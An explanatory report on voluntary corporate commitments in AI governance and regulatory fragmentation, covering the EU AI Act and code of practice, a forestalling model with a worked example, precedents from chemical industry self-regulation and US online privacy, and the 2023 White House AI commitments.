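# Voluntary corporate commitments in AI governance and regulatory fragmentation

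## What voluntary commitments and regulatory fragmentation are

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company about its conduct that no law requires it to make. Much of the governance of advanced AI has relied on such promises since July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight of them with the Biden administration (the 2023 White House commitments). Sixteen companies signed another set around the time of a summit in Seoul in 2024. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior figures from six companies signed a further accord, which he called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Most of the promises cover how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, test, guard and report on their models.

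Regulatory fragmentation usually means that the same activity faces different, overlapping or missing legal duties depending on the place, sector or regulator. The European Union has a broad statute, the AI Act. The United States has no equivalent, and its states, cities and sector regulators write their own rules. One day after the September accord, for example, California's governor signed new AI protections for workers. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes them as the first of their kind in the country.

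### Five forms of rule

In practice, commitments fall on a scale from voluntary to binding, and the simplest way to order them is by what happens to a company that breaks them. The example used throughout is a developer's promise to let outsiders test a powerful new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

The weakest commitments are unilateral policies. A developer might write on its website, for example, that independent experts will test its most capable models before release. The developer decides who counts as independent and which models count as most capable, and it can change the policy whenever it likes. This is the purest form of self-regulation, in which a company or industry writes rules and applies them to itself. A developer that skips the test risks bad press, unhappy staff and perhaps some lost customers. Outside groups try to increase these risks by publishing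 comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), for instance, covers eight developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud, and compares them with the European standard for such tests. The US Federal Trade Commission can also pursue companies that deceive consumers, and a false statement about safety testing may qualify, but a company can avoid that risk by promising less.

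Companies can also make voluntary commitments to a government. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), AI companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. They would draw on "independent domain experts" for all major public releases. The pledge covered only models more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. It contained no penalty and gave nobody the job of enforcing it, though the president could respond to a broken pledge with a public rebuke or support for a law. GovAI observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how test results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outsiders would see its final version. A developer could therefore have experts test an early version, ignore what they found, and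 still claim to have kept its promise.

Voluntary technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization or, in the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A standard would turn a promise of independent testing into a procedure by specifying what makes a tester independent, how long the tester can access the model, and what records the developer keeps. No authority punishes a developer for ignoring the standard, but the developer cannot then claim to conform, which matters if large customers or insurers insist on conformity. A standard matters much more once a statute refers to it. Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, a provider that complies with a harmonised European standard (one that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request) is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

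The next step is co-regulation, in which law sets the duty and a code, often drafted with industry, sets out one way to meet it. The main AI example is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI. Its version of the outside testing promise is far more exact than the American one. Developers of the most advanced models must have them tested by qualified external evaluators, meaning evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The evaluators must get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. A developer may skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified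 evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the voluntary code have less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove by other means that it meets the EU AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. A company that refuses to sign therefore has the same legal duties but a less certain way to show that it complies.

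A statute creates the duty itself. The AI Act places four duties on providers of the most advanced models, including model evaluation with adversarial testing, according to INNOQ's condensed edition, *Article 55*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

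This order ranks rules by their sanctions, not by how much they demand. Article 55(1) requires adversarial testing but doesn't mention outside testers. The detailed duty to use them is one step down, in the code that companies may decline to sign. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws of September 2026 that address another part of the same promise, the testers. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other creates a state registry by 2029 and from then on bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers. A binding law can therefore leave open whether anyone must test a given model before release.

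### Four components of fragmentation

People who complain of fragmentation often mean quite different things by it, and it helps to take the word apart.

Divergence means different places or regulators impose different duties on the same activity. In 2026 the California legislature passed SB 947, which would bar employers from disciplining or firing a worker based solely on an automated system's output. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state has such a ban.

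Duplication means a company owes the same duty to several authorities. Under the European code, a developer whose model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach must send an initial report within five days to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

Two duties conflict when a company cannot meet both. For example, a developer's duties would conflict if one regulator ordered it to keep its users' conversations for an investigation while another ordered it to delete them.

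A gap means no duty exists. In August 2026 the White House was drafting a process for vetting frontier models before release, but companies could choose whether to take part. Forlini (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the details.

These four problems impose different burdens on different people. A company can often deal with divergence by following the strictest rule everywhere, which is expensive but possible. Duplication takes up staff time. Conflict leaves a company with no lawful option. Gaps cost companies nothing but harm the people a rule might have protected, so it is unsurprising that business groups tend to talk about the other three. When California passed its auditing laws, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that a California-specific regime could add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still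 being developed. OpenAI supported the same laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, so the industry was divided even on this fairly narrow question.

Fragmentation also takes two forms, between jurisdictions and between sectors. The same hiring tool may be subject to different duties in California and Texas. The same language model may be subject to medical-device rules when a hospital uses it for diagnosis, credit law when a bank uses it to assess loans, and very little regulation when someone uses it for advice at home. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, could remove differences between states while leaving all those between sectors in place. If Congress displaced state laws without enacting duties of its own, it would replace differing state rules with a regulatory gap.

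### Who can make AI rules

In the United States, Congress can pass statutes that bind companies nationwide, and it can preempt state law. The president signs or vetoes those statutes and directs federal agencies through executive orders. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, and the next president can revoke it, as Trump did in January 2025 with Biden's main order on AI. Agencies write and enforce rules within the powers Congress has given them. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, regulates medical devices, and the Federal Trade Commission regulates unfair and deceptive business practices. States have broad power over areas such as employment, insurance and consumer protection, except where federal law or the Constitution limits it. Courts settle disputes over those limits. They also make law case by case. When a court holds one developer liable for harm, other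 developers learn what care they must take.

In the European Union, the Commission proposes legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, amend and adopt it. A regulation such as the AI Act then applies directly in all 27 member states. Enforcement is split between the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which handle most of the work on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points for this work, though the deadline was August 2025. Companies have the same written duties across the EU, but they may face active enforcement in one country and hardly any in another.

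### The case for decentralised rules

There is also a reasonable case for letting many authorities make rules, and it has two parts.

Regulatory fragmentation can let legislatures learn from one another. In a 1932 dissent, US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis argued that a single state could try a new policy without putting the rest of the country at risk. Colorado has since provided something close to an example in AI. It passed a broad law on high-risk systems in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one based on telling people when AI helps make decisions about them. Other legislatures could watch as Colorado worked through the difficulty on its own.

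Having several rules also spreads risk, because nobody yet knows which AI rules work well. If a single national rule turns out to be too weak, too strict or badly aimed, it is wrong everywhere, and the companies that have adapted to it may resist a change. Several rules also make it harder for an industry to get its way by persuading a single legislature.

Both arguments are stronger for some kinds of AI than for others. A state rule works as an experiment only if its effects stay mostly within that state. A rule on hiring software mostly affects local employers and workers, so researchers can compare the results with those in neighbouring states. A frontier model is the same product everywhere. If one large state requires a certain test before release, the developer will probably run it once for the whole country, which affects the other states whether they chose the rule or not. Harms also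 cross state lines, and a model that helps someone attack a power grid is not made safer by a better law in the neighbouring state. Keeping up with many rules is also harder for a company with two lawyers than for one with a hundred. Decentralised rules may therefore favour the largest companies, even if they make it harder for the industry to get what it wants from a single government.

### Two claims and a shared difficulty

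Critics argue that reliance on voluntary commitments fragments regulation and gives large technology firms more influence over policy. Csernatoni (2024) makes versions of both claims in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie Europe. She argues that without binding enforcement, companies can choose which guidelines to follow, and that influential players might come to dominate rule-making. She presents these as dangers and does not try to measure them. Her first point is also about which norms companies follow, which does not by itself show that voluntary commitments fragment the law.

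The mechanism usually proposed for that step is that pledges make a national law seem less urgent, so the national legislature waits while states or sector regulators write their own differing rules. Yet pledges could also make rules more alike. If many companies sign one text, legislators in several places may borrow from it and pass similar laws. Pledges may likewise either strengthen or weaken companies' influence over regulation. Companies that draft the promises get to define responsible conduct before any legislator does, and officials may come to depend on them for information. But a published promise also gives critics a definite standard to hold a company to, and legislators can cite it when the company says that a duty is impossible to meet.

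Both claims face the same difficulty, because legislative deadlock could cause both the pledges and the patchwork. If Congress cannot agree on an AI statute for reasons of its own, such as party division or rivalry between committees, a president who wants to act will turn to measures that don't need Congress, and company pledges are among the first available. State legislators who want to act will find no federal law in their way. The pledges and the patchwork would then develop at the same time without either causing the other. Large firms may also gain influence in the same period merely because blocking a bill is easier than passing one.

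The 2023 commitments fit this account fairly well. The White House called them a first step and wrote that new laws would be necessary, and the companies intended their promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. But a stopgap is also what we would expect if the forestalling argument is right, since a tolerable stopgap makes it easier to put off legislation. Where companies lobbied against a federal statute, they helped cause the deadlock, and an analyst who treats it as an outside cause will understate their influence.

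Some evidence can still separate the explanations. Forestalling is more likely if legislators cited the pledges as a reason to hold back, or if bills stalled soon after companies made promises on the same subject. It is less likely if regulation is most fragmented in areas the pledges barely touched, such as dismissal by algorithm. Comparing what companies asked for with what the final text contained helps assess influence, but the comparison must account for lobbying money, which would have bought some access with or without a pledge. The European Union provides a partial check on both claims because its legislature did act and its voluntary code is based on a single statute, so voluntary rules and a common legal duty can evidently coexist. The comparison is loose, though, because the European Union differs from the United States in many ways besides its use of pledges.

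## Industry self-regulation before AI pledges, 1984 to 2022

Companies made public promises about pollution and privacy before they made them about AI. Researchers have had decades to see what followed those earlier promises. Economists also have a fairly exact account of how a promise can hold off a law.

### How a pledge can forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that firms can prevent stricter laws by restraining themselves first. Consumers who want a stricter law have to learn the subject, find allies and lobby, and they will do so only if the law would improve things enough to justify the effort. Firms therefore restrain themselves enough that the further improvement from a law would no longer justify a campaign.

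In simplified form, let L be the value to the public of the law it could win, P the value of what firms already do voluntarily, and C the public's cost of organising. The public organises only if L − P exceeds C. The smallest pledge that prevents this is therefore worth L − C, and a firm that cares only about avoiding the law has no reason to offer more.

In this model, firms deter consumers from campaigning for a law by offering a pledge that makes them better off, so preventing the law need not hurt the public. If a law is worth 10 to consumers and campaigning for it costs them 7, winning it leaves them with a net gain of 3. They are better off with any pledge worth more than 3, provided that firms keep it.

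Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation led firms in the United States to release fewer toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat, since people who already belong to one can organise more easily, and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases. This supports the claim that firms restrain themselves because they fear a law, but it doesn't show that their restraint prevented one. A large conservation group can also embarrass a polluter or take it to court, which might have produced the same cuts.

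*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how regulation, self-regulation and boycotts interact over time. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A company may therefore gain from a pledge even if a law is bound to come eventually.

### A worked example with two states

In a federation, people can lobby either the national legislature or their own state's. The following example extends the model to that case. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from Maxwell and colleagues.

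Suppose a strict rule is worth 10 to the public and a pledge already delivers 6 of that, so a law would add 4. A federal campaign costs 7, while a state campaign costs 2 in state A, where the legislature is easy to reach, and 5 in state B. People try the federal route first, and if a federal law passes, the states have nothing to add.

Without the pledge, a federal law is worth 10 and campaigning for it costs 7, so people organise and the whole country gets one rule. With the pledge, the same law adds only 4, so nobody campaigns for it. A state campaign is still worthwhile in state A but not in state B, so the pledge leaves a law in state A and none in state B instead of one national rule. To prevent the law in state A as well, companies would have to raise the value of the pledge to 8, and they may prefer to accept one state's law.

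Now suppose Congress is deadlocked and a federal campaign costs 12. No federal law passes with or without the pledge, since even the full 10 is less than 12. Both states legislate without the pledge, but only state A does with it.

| Cost of federal campaign | Pledge | Federal law | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | Yes | Federal law applies | Federal law applies |
| 7 | Worth 6 | No | Own law | No law |
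| 12 | None | No | Own law | Own law |
| 12 | Worth 6 | No | Own law | No law |

Once companies have made the pledge, state A has a law and there is no law in state B or at the federal level, whether the federal campaign costs 7 or 12. The pledge prevented a federal law if the campaign costs 7, but only a law in state B if it costs 12, because deadlock had already ruled out a federal law. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence about whether Congress would have acted without the pledge.

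Deadlock also makes the pledge's effect on fragmentation ambiguous. If the two states would have written conflicting laws, the pledge prevents the conflict but leaves a gap. If state B would have copied state A's law, the pledge creates a difference between them.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

This assumes that the pledge delivers 6. If it delivers 1 but people believe it delivers 6, companies forestall the same laws for much less money. The chemical industry offers unusually good measurements of whether companies keep such promises.

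In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in the mid-1980s. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched its version in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

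*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the ten guiding principles and six codes of Responsible Care, a chemical industry program. Together they contained more than 100 management practices, but the codes didn't specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount, so a company could in principle have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the industry's trade association, with no requirement for an outside check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

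Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Optimists expected members to shame laggards in private meetings, adopt new norms and share good techniques. Pessimists expected poor performers to join and then make less effort, because membership would make it harder for outsiders to tell them from the other members.

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit:

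E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the size of the facility, and King and Lenox estimated the other three numbers separately for each branch of the industry and each year. A facility's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus E*, put on a standard scale. A positive score means the facility emits more than expected for its size and type.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, as were firms in dirtier branches of the industry. Larger firms and those with better-known names, as measured by a survey of business students, also joined more often, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

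From 1990 on, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference at firm level was 0.045 a year on the standard scale, about a ninth of the standard deviation of annual improvement. It was statistically significant, but not after King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between firms. With that control, an effect can be detected only through firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members down, and more confident that it did not speed them up.

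Absolute emissions followed a similar pattern. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After the programme began, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped mostly by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

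These figures have several limitations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison. The statistical models explain only a small part of the variation between firms. The codes also covered matters such as emergency planning, which a company could have improved greatly without changing its routine emissions.

King and Lenox trace the programme's weakness to the industry's aim of protecting its shared reputation. Overfishing hurts fishermen directly, so they have a reason to police one another. Pollution hurt chemical companies mainly through their shared reputation, which a trade association can protect by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. AI developers share a reputation in much the same way.

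Self-regulation worked better in the American nuclear industry. Joseph Rees studied the industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had far fewer companies to manage, and regulation limited the competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox hypothesize from this contrast that self-regulation needs explicit sanctions, and that outsiders who know enough to judge each company's performance should impose them.

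The chemical industry later moved in that direction. Speaking for the industry in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie said that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving the industry's programme. Outside criticism thus had some effect. But King and Lenox could measure the companies' performance only because federal law already required factories to report their emissions, and they note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

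### Whether pledges weaken demand for a law

A pledge that does little for the environment may still persuade people that they don't need a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), where "preempt" means forestall, tested this in experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. The conservation group Audubon helped the researchers study the activists. The experiments measured how companies' voluntary environmental programmes changed each group's demand for government regulation.

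Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The forestalling model predicts this, because a law adds more when some companies have stayed outside the programme. Full participation is hard to achieve among 1,500 chemical firms, but there are far fewer frontier AI developers. The White House announcement in 2023 involved only seven AI companies.

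Malhotra and colleagues describe voluntary programmes as an understudied source of corporate power, because most research on how business shapes policy concentrates on lobbying. A company's modest promise may weaken demand for a law before any lobbyist has to argue against it. The effect on officials matters particularly because they can drop a proposal that voters still want.

Still, these experiments measured attitudes to environmental rules, and a change in attitudes may not defeat a bill. In real politics, opponents attack a pledge's weak points, and an accident can quickly revive demand for a law. There is also little research on the question. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, observe that scholars had generally not asked whether private governance changes what voters want, and single out Malhotra and colleagues as an exception. They add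 that self-regulation can benefit the public by saving costs, but only if companies make a real effort.

### Online privacy in the United States

The closest precedent for AI is American online privacy, where companies promised to regulate themselves, Congress passed no general law, and the states eventually wrote their own.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying online privacy in 1995 and encouraged websites to regulate themselves. It judged them by four principles: sites should tell visitors what data they collect, give them a choice about further uses of that data, let them see and correct it, and keep it secure. In 1998 the FTC surveyed more than 1,400 sites and found that only 14% of those in its general sample disclosed anything about how they handled personal data. It asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy online, and Congress passed one four months later,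 according to the FTC's 1999 testimony.

For adults, the commission recommended waiting because it thought the industry's efforts were promising. In 1999 a Georgetown University survey of busy sites found that only 10% posted disclosures touching on all four principles. A majority of the commissioners still chose to give self-regulation more time.

By 2000 the FTC had lost patience with industry self-regulation. For its report *Privacy Online* (2000), staff examined a random sample of 335 high-traffic sites and 91 of the 100 busiest.

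| Share of sites that | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Collected personal information | 97% | 99% |
| Posted at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Met the standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Applied all four principles at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed a privacy seal | 8% | 45% |

Most sites posted a statement about privacy, but far fewer had adopted the practices. The industry relied mainly on privacy seals for enforcement. A site with a seal had joined a private programme that monitored its conduct, but hardly any sites in the random sample had a seal. The FTC could act against a company that broke its own privacy policy, but it generally could not require a company to have one.

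The Federal Trade Commission voted 3–2 to issue the report, which asked Congress to set basic privacy standards for all consumer websites while leaving a large role for self-regulation. Commissioner Swindle dissented, calling the report "embarrassingly flawed" in *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online* (2000). At a hearing three days after the report's release, most members of the Senate Commerce Committee seemed interested in some kind of law, at least on notice to consumers, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*. They had no specific bill before them.

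The FTC changed its position in October 2001, when its new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation", according to eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation* (2001). Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2001) reports that he thought privacy notices were a wasteful way to protect people, that collecting data offline could be just as harmful, and that Congress should not impose new costs on a slowing internet economy. He complained that "acres of trees died" to produce the privacy notices that a recent financial law had required banks to send their customers (Chief Marketer, *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda*). Instead of new legislation, he proposed stronger enforcement of existing law, and the FTC (2001) announced a 50% increase in its resources for privacy.

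The FTC asked Congress for a privacy statute in 2000, but Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. California passed one in 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy law to a popular vote, and the legislature passed its own version in exchange for him withdrawing the initiative. California was much like state A in the worked example because its initiative process gave campaigners an easier way to get a law than anything available in Washington.

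Other states followed, slowly at first. JD Supra's *A New Era of Comprehensive Privacy Laws* (2026) counts eight new state laws in 2023, seven in 2024 and none in 2025, which left 20 states with comprehensive laws in effect by January 2026. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed laws in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to 24 by the law blog Byte Back's count (2026). None of the four takes effect before 2027. Some tallies give 23 because they exclude Florida, whose law has a revenue threshold of more than $1 billion (Codamail, *US State Privacy Laws*, 2026).

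State privacy laws are more alike than their number suggests. Byte Back finds that most states are converging on a common model, and Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) describes the newest four laws as largely following it. Companies can still overlook the remaining differences. JD Supra gives the example of the right of access, which in one state may cover only the data that a person supplied directly. For the public, these differences matter less than the lack of a comprehensive law in 26 states, which contributes about as much to fragmentation as the laws in the other 24.

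Self-regulation clearly delayed the FTC's request for a law. In 1998 and 1999 the commission advised Congress to wait and gave the industry's efforts as a reason. By comparison, the same survey led to the children's law within months, in the one area where the commission did not defer to industry, though legislators also find it easier to agree on protecting children than on restricting the marketing data that companies collect from adults.

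Self-regulation explains much less about the years after 2000. By then the FTC had said publicly that self-regulation wasn't enough, and Muris's main objections concerned the cost and design of a law. His speech also came just over three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, when Congress had other priorities. Recent bills have run into a different obstacle. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *US State Privacy Laws Overview* (2025) notes that two federal proposals, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act and the American Privacy Rights Act, both set off disputes over preempting state laws.

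These causes may be connected. In 1998 or 2000, Congress could have acted without facing any comprehensive state privacy laws. Once California and other states had passed such laws, any federal bill threatened protections their residents already had, which made agreement harder. A two-year delay could therefore have had consequences for decades, although nobody can show that Congress would have passed a general law in 1998 if the FTC had asked for one.

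The case also differs from the forestalling model in that the model assumes a pledge works by satisfying the public. Few people seem to have been satisfied in 2000. In one survey that the FTC cited, 82% of respondents from online households agreed that government should regulate how online companies use personal information. The decision to wait came mainly from officials, who at first hoped self-regulation would work and later doubted that they could design a good law. The experiments with officials are therefore more relevant to this history than those with voters.

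### AI ethics principles from 2016 to 2022

AI companies began with looser promises than those of the chemical or internet industries. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that later brought in Apple, universities and campaign groups. It publishes research and recommends good practices, but has no power to inspect or punish its members. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes.

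Many companies also published their own principles. Google did so in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Most of its principles were general, such as avoiding unfair bias, but it also made a specific promise not to design AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise in February 2025, which it could do without anyone's permission.

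By 2019 the researchers Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. More than half of them mentioned transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what these principles meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in the same year that principles work in medicine because doctors have a common duty to their patients, a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal accountability when they fail. AI development had no comparable supports. Even Responsible Care had more, since it listed specific practices, required an annual report and could in theory expel a member. Most AI principles were so general that an outsider would have struggled to show that a company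 had broken them.

Little evidence suggests that these documents prevented legislation in Europe. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in 2019, and the Commission proposed the AI Act two years later. Congress passed no equivalent, but it had not passed a general privacy law either, so the principles are at most one of several possible causes. The 2023 White House commitments were still voluntary, but they included some actions outsiders could look for, such as testing a model before release.

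## 2023: the White House commitments and what companies did about them

In spring 2023 the Biden administration wanted to act on AI but had no new law to enforce. In May, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the president and vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July those four companies, together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, announced the eight commitments. Officials were also drafting an executive order and planned to seek bipartisan legislation, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

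Legislation was unlikely to come quickly because Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. The linguist Emily Bender suggested in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* that officials felt "stymied by the split Congress" and wanted to appear to be doing something. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits the deadlock explanation. Lawyers at DWT predicted in a client note, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), that binding rules would take time and that the government might use the pledges as a framework for them.

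Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the pledges as an "important bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16, as it prepared to release its Apple Intelligence features (Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024)).

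*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) notes that the White House changed the scope of the commitments for the September group. The July text covered only models more powerful than any on the market, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Without the change, a company that never overtook GPT-4 could have signed and had very few obligations.

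### What the companies promised

The table quotes wording from the White House text of July 2023, some of it specific enough for outsiders to check and some too vague to check. "Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Commitment | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models | Independent experts "for all major public releases" | "Significant attention" to listed risks |
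| 2. Share information about risks | "Establish or join a forum or mechanism" | "Work toward information sharing" |
| 3. Protect unreleased weights | Access only for "those whose job function requires it" | "Appropriately secure environment" |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | "Bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | "Weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors" |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | A tool to tell whether content "was created with their system" | "Robust mechanisms" |
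| 6. Report on models publicly | "The results of adversarial testing" | "Significant limitations in performance" |
| 7. Research risks to society | None | "Empowering trust and safety teams" |
| 8. Apply AI to major social problems | None | "Society's greatest challenges" |

Even the easier phrases leave loopholes. A company could join a forum but share no information with it, or offer a prize too small to interest anyone.

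Several promises also restated what some signatories already did. OpenAI had hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In 2021, Adobe and Microsoft had helped found an industry coalition on labelling the origin of digital content. Under the third promise, companies agreed to run an insider threat programme in line with the protection they gave their other valuable secrets, and they could keep the fourth by adding AI to an existing bug bounty programme.

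Critics suspected that the companies had influenced the wording. Bender thought its vagueness might reflect what the companies were willing to accept. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that the companies wanted a part in "helping to essentially develop the test by which they will be graded". Neither critic had evidence from the negotiations, but the text is consistent with their suspicion because it contains no test that a signatory could clearly fail.

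### From pledge to reporting duty

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models powerful enough to threaten national security. Companies had to tell the government how they were training these models, who held the weights, how they protected both the training process and the weights, and how the models had performed in red-team tests.

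The reporting requirements overlapped with the first and third commitments. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The red-teaming pledge had included all four subjects in some form, along with bias and discrimination, which were not on this list.

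The order set interim thresholds by computing power. A model came under the reporting duty if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size would reach the main threshold in

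10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 11.6 days at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of capacity, it would take about a month.

Biden used the Defense Production Act to impose these duties without Congress. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes the act as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. The duties were narrow. Section 4.2 required companies to report test results but did not expressly require them to run tests, and a company with alarming results could still release its model. The reports also went to the government, whereas companies had promised public reports in the sixth commitment.

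President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it. NIST's guidance on generative AI was already public, and companies could keep following it voluntarily. The pledges also remained in place because they had never depended on the order. The United States therefore returned to relying on promises for the subjects on which section 4.2 of the order had briefly imposed requirements.

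This history does not fit the simplest version of the argument that voluntary pledges forestall regulation. Officials obtained pledges in July and imposed duties on some of the same subjects by executive order in October. Congress did not obviously lose interest either. The day after the September signing, senators were due to meet AI executives at a closed-door forum, according to Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023). The pledges may even have made the order easier to write. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) describes the order as having "built on" them. But the order lasted less than 15 months, and it is unclear whether Congress would have passed something more durable without the pledges.

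### How the compliance study worked

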